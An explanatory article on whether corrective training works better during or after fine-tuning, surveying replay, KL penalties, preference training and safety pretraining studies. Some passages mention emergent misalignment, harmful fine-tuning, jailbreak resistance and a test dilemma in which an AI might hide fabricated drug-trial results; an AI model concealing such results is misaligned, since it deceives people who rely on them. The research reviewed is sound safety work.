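# Corrective training during or after fine-tuning: what the timing changes

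## What fine-tuning can erase, and the two times to correct it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on smaller, more specialised data. A company might fine-tune a language model that follows instructions well on internal documents, so that it can answer staff questions. Afterwards the model may know the documents but follow instructions badly. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which the score on a standard instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests or its recall of facts. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting.

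The usual remedy is corrective data, meaning examples of the behaviour the developer wants to keep or restore. These may be original training data, a substitute for it, or the model's own output. The developer can mix them into the fine-tuning run (correction during training) or train on them separately after that run finishes (correction after training). The same examples can produce different models depending on when they are used, because of how training changes a network's weights.

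### How training moves a model

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training needs a loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly on a batch of examples. For language models this is usually the next-token loss: the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight and points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so a gradient step moves the weights the other way:

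$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \nabla L(\theta_k)$$

$\theta_k$ stands for all the weights after *k* steps, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, which scales each step. Most runs vary the learning rate on a schedule. It rises from near zero to a peak during warmup, then falls during decay, often almost to zero. The same gradient therefore moves the weights further near the peak than in the last steps of the run. Few developers use the plain rule. Adam, a common optimiser, adjusts each weight's step using running averages of that weight's recent gradients and of their squares. A run has converged when further steps at the current learning rate barely lower the loss.

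Pretraining applies the next-token loss to a very large body of text and gives the model its general command of language and facts. Thinking Machines describes the usual order as pretraining, then training on a particular domain, then training in behaviour, such as following instructions. The office assistant above didn't follow this order, because it was trained on documents after it had already learned to follow instructions.

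Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add to them. The model's behaviour can still change, because the added matrices affect its output. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, used a memory-saving form of LoRA to train the open model Mistral-7B to label the sentiment of a text with a code. The model's accuracy on a small set of earlier questions fell from 100% to 5.43%.

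Training text can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained, or off-policy, meaning taken from another source, such as a person or a stronger model. With off-policy text, the model trains only on contexts that the other source produces, so it gets no training in how to continue after an early mistake that the source would never make.

### Forgetting and rehearsal before language models

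In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit addition facts that contain a one. Once the network had mastered them, they trained it on the 17 facts that contain a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five training trials, to 1% by the tenth and to zero by the fifteenth. Roger Ratcliff found the same collapse in other networks in 1990. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. In the network, the same weights stored both the old facts and the new ones, and the second phase of training did not penalise it for getting the old ones wrong.

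The score alone sometimes overstated the damage. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, measured how long a network took to relearn the original material, and networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly. This "savings" measure was an early test of correction after training. Later researchers found networks that forgot more deeply and relearned more slowly.

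Correction during training also dates from this period, when it was called rehearsal. Ratcliff had tried retraining a network on its most recently learned items along with each new one, with limited success. Anthony Robins, in *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal* (1995), got much better retention by drawing a fresh random sample of old items for every pass through the data. Robins also described pseudorehearsal, for cases where the old items are no longer available. Before the new training begins, the developer feeds random inputs to the network, records its outputs, and uses these pairs in place of the old items. Both methods are now called replay, and the second suits language models well. For example, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use text that a model generates in place of its own pretraining data.

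### The two schedules

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before fine-tuning, $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss on the new task and $L_{\text{corr}}$ the loss on the corrective data. Correction during training starts from $\theta_0$ and minimises a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{corr}}(\theta)$$

The number λ sets how heavily the old behaviour counts. Some developers write it into the loss, while others set it indirectly through the share of old examples in each batch.

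Correction after training has two phases:

1. Start from $\theta_0$ and minimise $L_{\text{new}}$ alone until convergence. Call the resulting weights $\theta_1$.
2. Start from $\theta_1$ and minimise either $L_{\text{corr}}$ alone, or $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{corr}}$.

If the second phase keeps the new-task data, it minimises the same function as correction during training. The two differ only in their starting point and any changes the developer makes to the learning rate. The timing can still affect the final model, because large networks have many sets of weights with nearly equal loss, and the starting point can determine which of them training reaches. A second phase on $L_{\text{corr}}$ alone can also make the model forget the new task, because nothing in its loss preserves performance on that task.

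The effect of the added term shows up in a single plain gradient step. Write $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{corr}}$ for the gradients of the two losses at the current weights. For a small step of size η, the corrective loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\left(g_{\text{corr}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \lambda \lVert g_{\text{corr}} \rVert^2\right)$$

Where the tasks conflict, the first product is negative, and training on the new task alone raises the old loss. The λ term counteracts that rise, but it shrinks to zero as the corrective loss reaches a local minimum. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for small enough steps, and they warn that more replay is not always better, since a larger λ also affects learning of the new task. When correction comes after training, λ is zero during the first phase, so the old loss can keep rising unopposed until that phase ends.

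Research on model safety already distinguishes these two times. *Antibody* (2026) sorts defences against harmful fine-tuning partly by whether they mix safety examples into the run or realign the model afterwards. It gives a reason for waiting: defences during the run may work only under certain training settings, while later repair gives the provider more control over the model it releases. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) argues for correcting during fine-tuning, to prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

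### Two forms of corrective loss

The simplest corrective loss is the ordinary next-token loss on a set *D* of corrective texts:

$$L_{\text{corr}}^{\text{NTP}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The alternative is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the model with a frozen reference, normally the model as it was before fine-tuning, across every token *v* in the vocabulary:

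$$L_{\text{corr}}^{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \sum_t \sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

The penalty is zero when the two models predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions diverge. Marek and colleagues show that if the reference model generated the texts, the KL penalty and the next-token loss differ on average only by a constant, so their gradients are equal in expectation. The next-token gradient is noisier, though. Suppose the reference gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3, and the model in training gives the same probabilities. The KL gradient is zero, but the next-token loss uses only the token sampled from the reference, so its gradient raises the probability of A on some draws and B on others. These changes cancel out over many samples, but a small batch can leave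 a net change.

The choice of text matters too, and so does the direction of the comparison. Kaczér and colleagues compute their KL penalty on the new training data, which restrains the model on the very prompts where the new task asks it to change. Thinking Machines lets the model in training write the text and reverses the roles of the two distributions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta} \sum_t \left[\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

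This reverse form penalises the model for writing text to which the reference assigns low probability. The forward form instead penalises it for assigning too little probability to text that is likely under the reference. Distillation means training one model to match the probabilities of another, called the teacher.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a developer mixes a few old examples into fine-tuning, finds that forgetting persists, and then repairs the model with a long separate run. The repair may have worked because it came later, or because it was bigger. To isolate the timing, an experiment has to hold six things fixed:

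- The corrective examples. Otherwise the test may compare two datasets.
- The number of passes over those examples.
- Total compute. A separate repair run adds steps unless something else gets shorter. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), more replay in the second stage comes with fewer steps in the first, which keeps the total constant.
- The objective. Ma and colleagues replaced half of the next-token weight on old examples with a KL penalty, and the old loss over the run was higher in both models they tested. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise separates copying the original model's outputs from training on supplied safe answers, because the same replayed samples may lead to different safety outcomes.
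- The learning-rate schedule. Examples mixed into a decaying run meet a falling rate, while a repair run often begins with re-warming, which raises the rate again. Marek and colleagues found that a lower fine-tuning rate by itself reduces forgetting, at the price of more steps.
- Whether the repair run still contains new-task data.

The Adam optimizer complicates even a carefully matched comparison of correction during and after fine-tuning. Its running averages combine gradients from old and new examples within one run, but a separate run usually resets them.

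Few studies hold all six fixed. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) comes closest. Qiu notes that reports on recent models with a final recovery stage do not compare the alternatives under the same training budget. In the study, a model with 1.5 billion weights learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in turn. One version replayed prompts from earlier subjects during every stage. The other had no replay until a 70-step recovery stage at the end. Both trained for 174 steps with the same token-level loss and a constant learning rate. Over two training runs, their averages on 14 benchmarks differed by 0.12 points, well within the noise, and both ended almost six points above a version with no correction.

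That is good evidence against a large effect of timing in this setting, though the two methods were not fully matched. Replay used the model from the end of the previous stage as its teacher, and that model may already have forgotten something. Recovery used a separate snapshot for each subject, saved just after the model had learned it. Replay also gave logic 28 steps and safety 7, while recovery gave every subject 14, including the newest. Training on each new subject was fixed at only 20 or 21 steps, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a long run to convergence.

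Ma and colleagues controlled the examples more tightly but kept everything within one run. They showed a model the same 228 old examples in the same order, either early, evenly throughout or late in training, with identical new-task data and 128 updates each time. Mistral-7B kept 98.37% of its old answers under even replay and 97.83% under late replay, a difference of one answer out of 184. Qwen2.5-7B kept all of its old answers under every schedule. Although the final answers barely differed, the loss on old examples rose above its starting level during training under late replay but not under even replay. Because new-task data was present throughout, late replay only partly approximates a separate repair.

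A third result favours correction during training. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Qiu, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) got higher scores from distillation interleaved with training than from distillation afterwards. The study that disagrees with theirs replayed stored examples with correct labels, whereas both of Qiu's versions trained on text the model wrote itself, so the disagreement may come from the data as much as from the timing.

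## Joint and sequential training on two objectives

A model with two weights is small enough that we can work out by hand the separate effects of repairing it late and of leaving out the new task's data.

### A two-weight example

For an input $(x_1, x_2)$, the model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and the new example has input (1, 1) and target 0. Training starts at weights (1, 0), so the model outputs 1 for both inputs, which is correct for the old example and wrong for the new one.

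Let the loss on each example be half the squared error. Its gradient is the error times the input:

$$\nabla L(w) = (w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

Each step on a single example therefore moves the weights along that example's input. Training on the new example lowers both weights by equal amounts until they sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The new answer is now correct, but the old answer has dropped to 0.5 because both examples use the first weight. Repairing with the old example alone changes only the first weight and ends at (1, −0.5), which restores the old answer but undoes half of the correction to the new one.

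Joint training has to satisfy both $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, and only (1, −1) does. The summed loss has no other minimum, so gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to that point from any starting point, including the damaged weights (0.5, −0.5).

| Training, each run to convergence | Final weights | Old answer (target 1) | New answer (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
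| New example only | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| New only, then old only | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both from the start | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| New only, then both | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Here lateness does no harm to the final model. The repair on the old example fails because it leaves out the new one.

A developer who can only train on one example at a time could keep alternating. A second run on the new example gives (0.75, −0.75), and a second repair gives (1, −0.75), so the remaining error has gone from 0.5 to 0.25. Each further cycle halves it again. The general rule comes from Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Gradient descent on a linear task, run to convergence, stops at the nearest weights that fit the task. Starting from zero weights, and alternating between two tasks that share a solution $w^\star$, the distance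 after an even number *k* of runs obeys

$$\lVert w_k - w^\star \rVert^2 \le (\cos^2\theta)^{k-1} \lVert w^\star \rVert^2$$

where θ is the smallest nonzero angle between the tasks' inputs. In the example θ is 45° and cos² θ is one half, hence the halving. Tasks at right angles don't interfere at all. After a single pass, the worst-case forgetting is greatest at intermediate angles like this one. After many cycles it is greatest for nearly parallel tasks, since each run then covers so little of the remaining distance.

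Extra weights don't change the conclusion about lateness. With a thousand weights, many settings would fit both examples, but an early and a late joint run would still end at the same one. The new-task phase moves the weights only along the new inputs. The late joint run also trains on those inputs, so it can correct that movement, and no phase moves the weights in directions that the inputs don't cover.

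### Partial data and conflicting tasks

Developers of language models rarely have all the old data, as the developer in the two-weight example did. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) shows that replaying only a sample of it can make a model forget more. Take two old inputs, A and B, and a new input, C. A and C are at right angles, while B overlaps with both. Training on C alone disturbs the answer to B but not the answer to A. If the developer replays B alongside C, the weights also move along B, which disturbs the answer to A. When A appears in many earlier tasks and B in only one, replaying B increases total forgetting. A late repair on B alone would disturb the answer to A too, so the problem comes from the sample rather than the timing. For some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples also increases forgetting on average.

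Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, compare the two timings directly, and their result cuts against joint training. They study linear models with more weights than examples, where each task has its own true weights, $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$. One method trains on the new data and stored old data together. The other converges on the new data first and then trains on the old data alone. For two tasks, the late method forgets less exactly when

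$$\frac{\xi_1 \lVert w_1^* - w_2^* \rVert^2 + \xi_2 \sigma^2}{\lVert w_1^* \rVert^2} > 1$$

Here σ is the noise in the targets, and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are positive constants. Late correction therefore does better when the tasks are different enough. A similar condition applies to the average error over both tasks, so late correction can still do better even after counting the harm to the new task.

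This is consistent with the two-weight example. Deng and colleagues measure how far the model is from each task's true weights, which determines its error on unseen inputs, and joint training still fits every stored example. A likely reason it does worse on unseen inputs is that fitting conflicting examples at once takes a bigger change in the weights. In the two-weight example, joint training moved the weights a distance of 1, while the two separate runs moved them a net distance of 0.5.

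Deng and colleagues trained an image classifier with most of the old data mixed in, and left only the least similar old task until afterwards. Final accuracy on a sequence of 20 image tasks was 72.31%, compared with 67.99% when they mixed in all the old data. This is decent evidence for varying the timing by task, though the comparison doesn't test leaving all the old data until the end.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

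Language model developers face the two-objective problem when they train a model first on example answers and then on preferences. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains on the example answers with the next-token loss. A common method for the second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The DPO loss falls as the model, compared with a frozen reference model, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

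Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that running the stages one after the other can leave a gap that more training doesn't close. They measure how far the weighted loss is above its minimum:

$$G_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\left[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta') + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\right]$$

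The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, with *T* steps of each. It assumes that the model's internal features are fixed and bounded, so training changes only the final layer, which turns features into probabilities. Both losses are then convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum. Under these assumptions, there are datasets for which the expected gap stays above a positive constant for every sufficiently large *T*.

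The proof needs only one weight, one preference pair and one SFT example. After simplification, the losses are

$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \log(1 + e^{\theta/2 + 5}), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \log(1 + e^{-\theta/2})$$

DPO pushes θ down and SFT pushes it up. With equal weighting, the weighted loss is lowest at θ = −5. But a long SFT phase raises θ back to zero or above, where that loss is at least 0.25 higher. Further SFT steps keep raising θ because the SFT gradient never quite reaches zero.

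This existence result shows that sequential training can fail badly on some data, but it doesn't establish how common such data is. As in the two-weight example, sequential training fails because nothing in the last phase preserves performance on the first objective.

The proposed remedy, ALRIGHT, picks one objective at random for each step, choosing DPO with probability λ. On average, its steps follow the gradient of the weighted loss. Fernando and colleagues prove that its expected gap shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. A variant called MAXRIGHT trains on whichever objective currently has the larger weighted gap. Computing both losses at every step added as much as 58% to the running time in the experiments, and both methods avoid doing so.

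The guarantee for ALRIGHT holds from any starting weights, which affect only the size of the bound. A joint run that started from the sequentially trained model would therefore also close the gap. So the two theorems together compare training on both objectives with training that drops one, but they don't show that joint training has to come early.

The main experiment used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The sequential runs did SFT first, the reverse of the order in the theorem, and divided four epochs (passes through the data) between the stages. The joint runs used matching values of λ. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to a reference answer from the preference dataset.

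| Measure | SFT epochs : DPO epochs | Sequential | Both losses every step | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3 : 1 | 73.18% | 73.45% | 74.66% | 72.35% |
| MMLU | 2 : 2 | 72.80% | 73.40% | 72.65% | 73.42% |
| MMLU | 1 : 3 | 72.68% | 72.29% | 75.50% | 74.24% |
| Win rate | 3 : 1 | 57.19% | 81.88% | 88.28% | 86.56% |
| Win rate | 2 : 2 | 65.62% | 84.22% | 85.78% | 86.09% |
| Win rate | 1 : 3 | 59.38% | 88.42% | 87.34% | 83.75% |

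The MMLU differences are small and don't consistently favour either method. The win rates favour joint training by a large margin, about 19 to 31 points. Forgetting doesn't obviously explain this gap, because the sequential model had just finished preference training and would be expected to be weak on the SFT objective instead. With the same training order on a smaller model, Pythia 1B, sequential training came closer to the best DPO loss than the joint methods did. The last stage may have damaged the general quality of the answers. Overtraining could also account for part of the difference, since the joint runs had a stopping rule and the sequential runs had none.

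The Pythia results fit the theory better when DPO came first, as in the theorem. Sequential training favoured the SFT objective even after five epochs of DPO and only one of SFT.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models to proprietary documents, describes a separate SFT stage that rapidly degraded general ability even though the data included replay. The developers switched from this stage to DPO, adding an SFT component where a task needed it.

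### Uneven forgetting under sequential DPO

Average scores can also hide which examples a later stage has damaged. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one preference objective and then another. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. They measured the margin, which is how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than the original model did. They also measured the percentage of answer pairs with a positive margin, where 50% is neutral.

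Training on one objective sometimes weakened another and sometimes strengthened it. When training for harmlessness followed training for helpfulness on one dataset, the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% and the share of positive pairs fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. In the reverse order, the harmlessness margin fell by only 23.6%. Instruction following and honesty each improved with training on the other. Training on honesty raised the instruction-following margin from 8.195 to 15.114.

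Results varied between pairs even within one run. In the run with the 68.8% loss, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved on a per-token version of the margin, while the pairs on which the model had been most confident lost the most. On another dataset, the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled after harmlessness training, but the share of positive pairs fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others, so a developer who checks only the average could conclude that this model needs no correction.

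Bhandari and colleagues found that the two objectives' gradients were almost at right angles, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. Direct conflict would make the gradients point in opposite directions, so the researchers suggest that indirect drift is a better explanation. The evidence is thin because it comes from five to eight measurements per run against one fixed batch of old examples. The effect of a slightly negative cosine can also add up over the roughly 281 steps of a stage, since forgetting depends on the size of the gradients as well as their angle. The study had no joint or replay runs, so it doesn't show whether correction during or after fine-tuning would have prevented the losses.

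### What else could make lateness matter

If joint training recovers everything in a linear model even when it starts late, then any lasting harm from starting late in a deep network must have another cause. One candidate is that deep networks have many minima, and a long phase on the new task can lead later joint training to a different one.

Training also stops after a finite number of steps, often at a low learning rate, so a repair that continues at that rate could stop well short of a solution it would eventually have reached. In the two-weight example, each step at learning rate η multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the joint error by about 1 − 0.38η. If the small learning rates of a repair run add up to 1, the run removes only about a third of that part. They must add up to about 12 to remove 99%.

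The order and duration of training stages appear to matter in language models. *SRFT* (2025) reports that SFT after reinforcement learning (training a model on scores for its own outputs) gave worse results on every benchmark than the opposite order. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning can restore abilities lost during SFT, but not if SFT has gone on for too long. In both studies the objective changes between stages, so neither isolates the effect of the starting weights.

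## Early and late correction in models trained from scratch

A deep network, unlike a linear model, could end at a worse minimum if joint training starts late. Researchers can test this by training a network from random weights and adding one component, such as a penalty or a set of examples, at different points in the run. These experiments concern initial training rather than fine-tuning, but they address the same question of whether an added objective still works once the network has largely settled.

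### Weight decay switched on late

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights. It adds a second term to the loss:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Weight decay has the same form as correction during training, except that its second term needs no data. Developers use it because it usually improves a network's accuracy on examples outside the training set. Methods with this purpose are called regularisation. Another is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training examples, for instance by cropping and mirroring images.

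In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most runs lasted 200 epochs. They switched a regulariser off partway through some runs and on partway through others. In a third set, they applied it only during a 50-epoch window.

ResNet-18's test error on CIFAR-10 was 7% when weight decay began at epoch 50, compared with 5% when it began at the start. From epoch 50 onwards the two runs had the same loss function, data and learning rates, so the difference comes from the weights they had reached by then. Switching weight decay off after about 100 epochs made no measurable difference. For All-CNN, switching it off at epoch 75 improved accuracy.

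The window runs show how quickly the benefit fades. The table below gives the gain over a run without weight decay. The last column is the sum of the learning rates within each window, where the rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 3% per epoch.

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy | Share of the run's total learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 points | 78% |
| 25–75 | 1.39 points | 37% |
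| 50–100 | 0.24 points | 17% |

Golatkar and colleagues call the early phase a critical period, a stage of learning in which a temporary condition has permanent effects. The idea comes from biology, where deficits early in development can cause lasting harm in humans and songbirds. Achille, Soatto and Matteo Rovere had already reported critical periods in deep networks.

Accuracy depended more on having weight decay early in training than on having it at the end. Networks that stopped using it at epoch 100 still reached about 5% error, while those that started using it at epoch 50 ended near 7%. This contradicts the usual explanation, which is that many settings of the weights fit the training data and weight decay favours small ones, which generalise better. If that explanation were right, accuracy should depend on whether the penalty is still there at the end of the run. The networks that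 started late weren't stuck, because their weights kept changing after the switch. Weight decay in epochs 50–100 even produced smaller weights than weight decay in epochs 0–50, but lower accuracy.

Golatkar and colleagues also measured Fisher information, which indicates how sharply curved the loss is around the current weights. Across the ResNet-18 runs, its peak during training correlated strongly with test accuracy (0.92), but its final value had no significant correlation (0.29). They conclude that weight decay steers the early phase of training towards a region with many good solutions, and that it then matters little which of them the network reaches.

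A competing explanation is the learning rate, which is highest in the same epochs. By epoch 50 it has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.02, and the remaining 150 epochs account for only 22% of the learning rate summed over the run. A late penalty could still shrink the weights, but the steps may have been too small to move the network to a better region. If so, a late penalty might work if the developer raised the learning rate again.

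The additional runs don't show which of the two explanations is correct. A schedule that cut the learning rate tenfold every 60 epochs gave similar results, but its rate was also highest at the start. A constant rate would have distinguished between them, but those runs were inconclusive. At a constant rate of 0.001, test error was almost twice as high as under the other schedules.

The benefit of data augmentation depended much less on timing. In the window runs, it was roughly the same at any stage, except in networks without batch normalisation (a technique that rescales a network's internal signals), where augmentation mattered most in the middle epochs. Corrective examples resemble data augmentation more than weight decay because they also change the training data, so the critical period for weight decay may overstate the disadvantage of adding them late.

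### Feedback throughout training or only at the end

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) varied the point in training at which they corrected the behaviour of a small language model with 124 million weights. Their three separate goals were for the model to avoid offensive text, avoid leaking personal information, and write Python code that follows the language's style guide. For each goal, they used an automatic scorer in place of human judgement.

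Their most successful method was conditional training, which works as follows:

1. The scorer rates every sentence of the training text, or every line of code.
2. The developer puts a "good" marker before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before each of the others.
3. The model trains on all of the text, including the markers, with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. To generate text, the developer gives the model a "good" marker to continue from.

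If $c^i$ is the marker before segment $x^i$, the loss for one document is

$$L_{\text{cond}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(c^i, x^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i})$$

The model still learns grammar and facts from the bad segments, but learns to produce such text after the "bad" marker. Deleting low-scoring documents would lose that information. On offensive text, conditional training throughout the run lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

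To test the timing, the researchers took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of a 3.32-billion-token run and trained them with feedback for the remainder. The late runs used the same batches in the same order as the original run. The researchers reset the learning-rate schedule, as is standard when fine-tuning a pretrained model, so that the late feedback wasn't applied at an already decayed rate. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each late method.

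For personal information, the score is the number of detected items, such as names and telephone numbers, per character of generated text:

| Feedback applied to | Tokens with feedback | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| The last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| The last 10% | about 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last score, which must be a mistake because that is the size of the whole run. The method description gives 300 million tokens, and the figure captions give 330 million, a tenth of the total.

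Early feedback also made the model more resistant to hostile prompts. The researchers had another language model write prompts designed to draw out personal information and refine them over ten rounds. The model with feedback throughout reached only after all ten rounds the leakage score that a late-corrected model had after one.

These results don't isolate timing, because the late runs also received less correction. The score improves steadily as the share of text with feedback grows from 10% to 50% to 100%, but quantity alone could produce the same pattern. Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback. The experiment is good evidence against leaving correction to a short final phase, but it doesn't show that the same feedback works better earlier.

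### The same examples at the start or at the end

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) removed this imbalance. They started from a constitution, a written statement of the values the finished assistant should have. Another model then wrote first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, commenting on their content in light of those values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

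One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another trained on ordinary text for the first 90% of the run and on the reflections only in the last stage. That stage repeated the annotated documents as context, but only the reflections counted towards the loss, so both models trained on the same set of tokens. Both then received identical fine-tuning on conversations.

The researchers tested the models' values with moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The early model chose the risky option less often than the late model. The gap was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and about 19 points for one with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens.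 On the harder questions about the constitution, the early model's advantage grew from about 7 points to 14.

At the larger scale, models trained with late reflections did almost no better on the dilemmas than a model trained without reflections. The researchers also raised the share of safety data in the later fine-tuning from 0% to 60% of the examples, but this had little effect on the models' values.

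Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The late model, however, resisted them as well as the early model or slightly better, possibly because it had trained on the reflections more recently. A third model, trained on the reflections in both stages, matched the early model's advantage on values and resisted jailbreaks better than the early model did, though it had trained on every reflection twice.

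This is the strongest evidence here that timing matters when the examples stay the same, but Minder and colleagues didn't use the same learning rate for the early and late reflections. The model trained on the early reflections mostly at the peak rate, and on the late ones as the rate fell to zero, at an average of about half the peak. As with weight decay, some of the early advantage may come from larger weight updates.

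The advantage on the dilemmas also required later fine-tuning conversations that expressed the same values in the same style as the reflections. When those conversations kept the original answers from standard datasets, the early model's values didn't carry over to the dilemmas.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that late data can work almost as well as early data, even in much smaller amounts. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added synthetic documents about AI systems that choose safe actions in high-stakes situations. One model trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout pretraining. Another trained on about 500 million tokens of them, mixed with an equal amount of earlier data, in a short run at the very end. After identical fine-tuning, the early model chose the misaligned answer to two-option questions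 13.2% of the time, and the late model 15.2%.

The late model had roughly a tenth of the synthetic data, so the comparison was biased against it. The remaining difference of two points is small, and the researchers did not repeat the runs with different random seeds because pretraining is expensive. The late model also did slightly better on general capability tests, averaging 47% against 45%. For a developer with an existing model, the short run is far cheaper than starting again.

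Tice and colleagues may disagree with Minder and colleagues because their tests measure different things. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents about similar scenarios for each of 2,671 test questions. Late training may be enough to teach a model how to act in situations the data describes. The dilemmas in Minder and colleagues' study required the model to apply general values to situations outside the training data, where early training had its largest advantage. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their documents, fine-tuning and model size.

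### Why the best start depends on the decoding method

If earlier were always better, a correction that starts with the first token should beat one that starts later. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested this on models with 1.7 billion weights and 600 billion tokens of training text. They combined three interventions:

- Rewriting harmful documents so that they keep the useful information but explain the danger.
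- Turning the most harmful documents into conversations in which the assistant refuses a request.
- Inserting a warning marker at random positions in harmful text, with a 5% chance at each token.

The interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training tokens and continued to the end, so even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of training. Before they began, the models trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. A further condition, labelled 100%, used safe text for the whole run with no interventions, so it is a comparison with filtering rather than an example of correction after training.

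The researchers generated answers in two ways. Ordinary top-k sampling drew each token from the ten most probable candidates. The other method, SafeBeam, developed ten continuations in parallel and discarded the half in which the warning marker was most likely to come next. SafeBeam works only if the model has learned to associate the marker with harmful content.

Under ordinary sampling, models whose interventions began at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe text produced the most harmful completions before instruction tuning. Under SafeBeam, starting the intervention at 0% worked best.

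This is probably because the two methods have different requirements. SafeBeam depends on how reliably the model predicts the marker, and an early start gives the model more training on that prediction. The models' internal activity supports this explanation. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the activity in each model's last layer, and it worked best for models trained on marked text from the beginning.

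Ordinary sampling doesn't use the marker to choose between answers, so its output depends on which text the model is already likely to write. Sam and colleagues suggest that a period of general training on safe text provides a better foundation for the later interventions.

An earlier start also meant more tokens of rewritten and marked text, which could account for the advantage of the 0% start under SafeBeam. But quantity can't explain the results under ordinary sampling, where starting later made models safer despite giving them less of this text, at least among starts that left a large part of the run for correction.

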